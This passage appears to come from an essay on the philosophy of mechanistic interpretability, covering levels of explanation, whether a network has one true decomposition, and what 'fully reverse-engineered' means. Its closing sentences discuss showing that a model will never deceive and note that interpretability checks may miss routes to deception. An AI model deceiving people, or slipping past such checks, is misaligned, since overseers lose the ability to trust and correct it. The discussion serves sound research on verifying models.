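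They propose working at several levels together, asking what the system achieves, what procedure it follows and which components carry it out, and using each answer to constrain the others. They warn against expecting a complete list of parts to be enough. Neuroscientists who set out to map every connection in the brain hoped this would lead to explanations of thought, but one critic says they "overpromised and underdelivered".

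It is less clear what would make a mechanism complete. Rabiza, like the mechanists in biology, holds that where researchers stop looking for smaller parts depends on their interests. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a way of dividing it by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sounds more favourable to the ambitious programme. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined.

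These positions are compatible if several explanations can fit the same network, as the 85 perfect circuits for XOR suggest. In that case, "fully reverse-engineered" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which questions the explanation has to answer. This is easy for a researcher who wants to know why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary". But a researcher who wants to show that a model will never deceive anyone has to find a way of dividing the network that reveals every possible route to deception, and she can't tell whether she has found one from its predictive accuracy on the cases she has tried alone.
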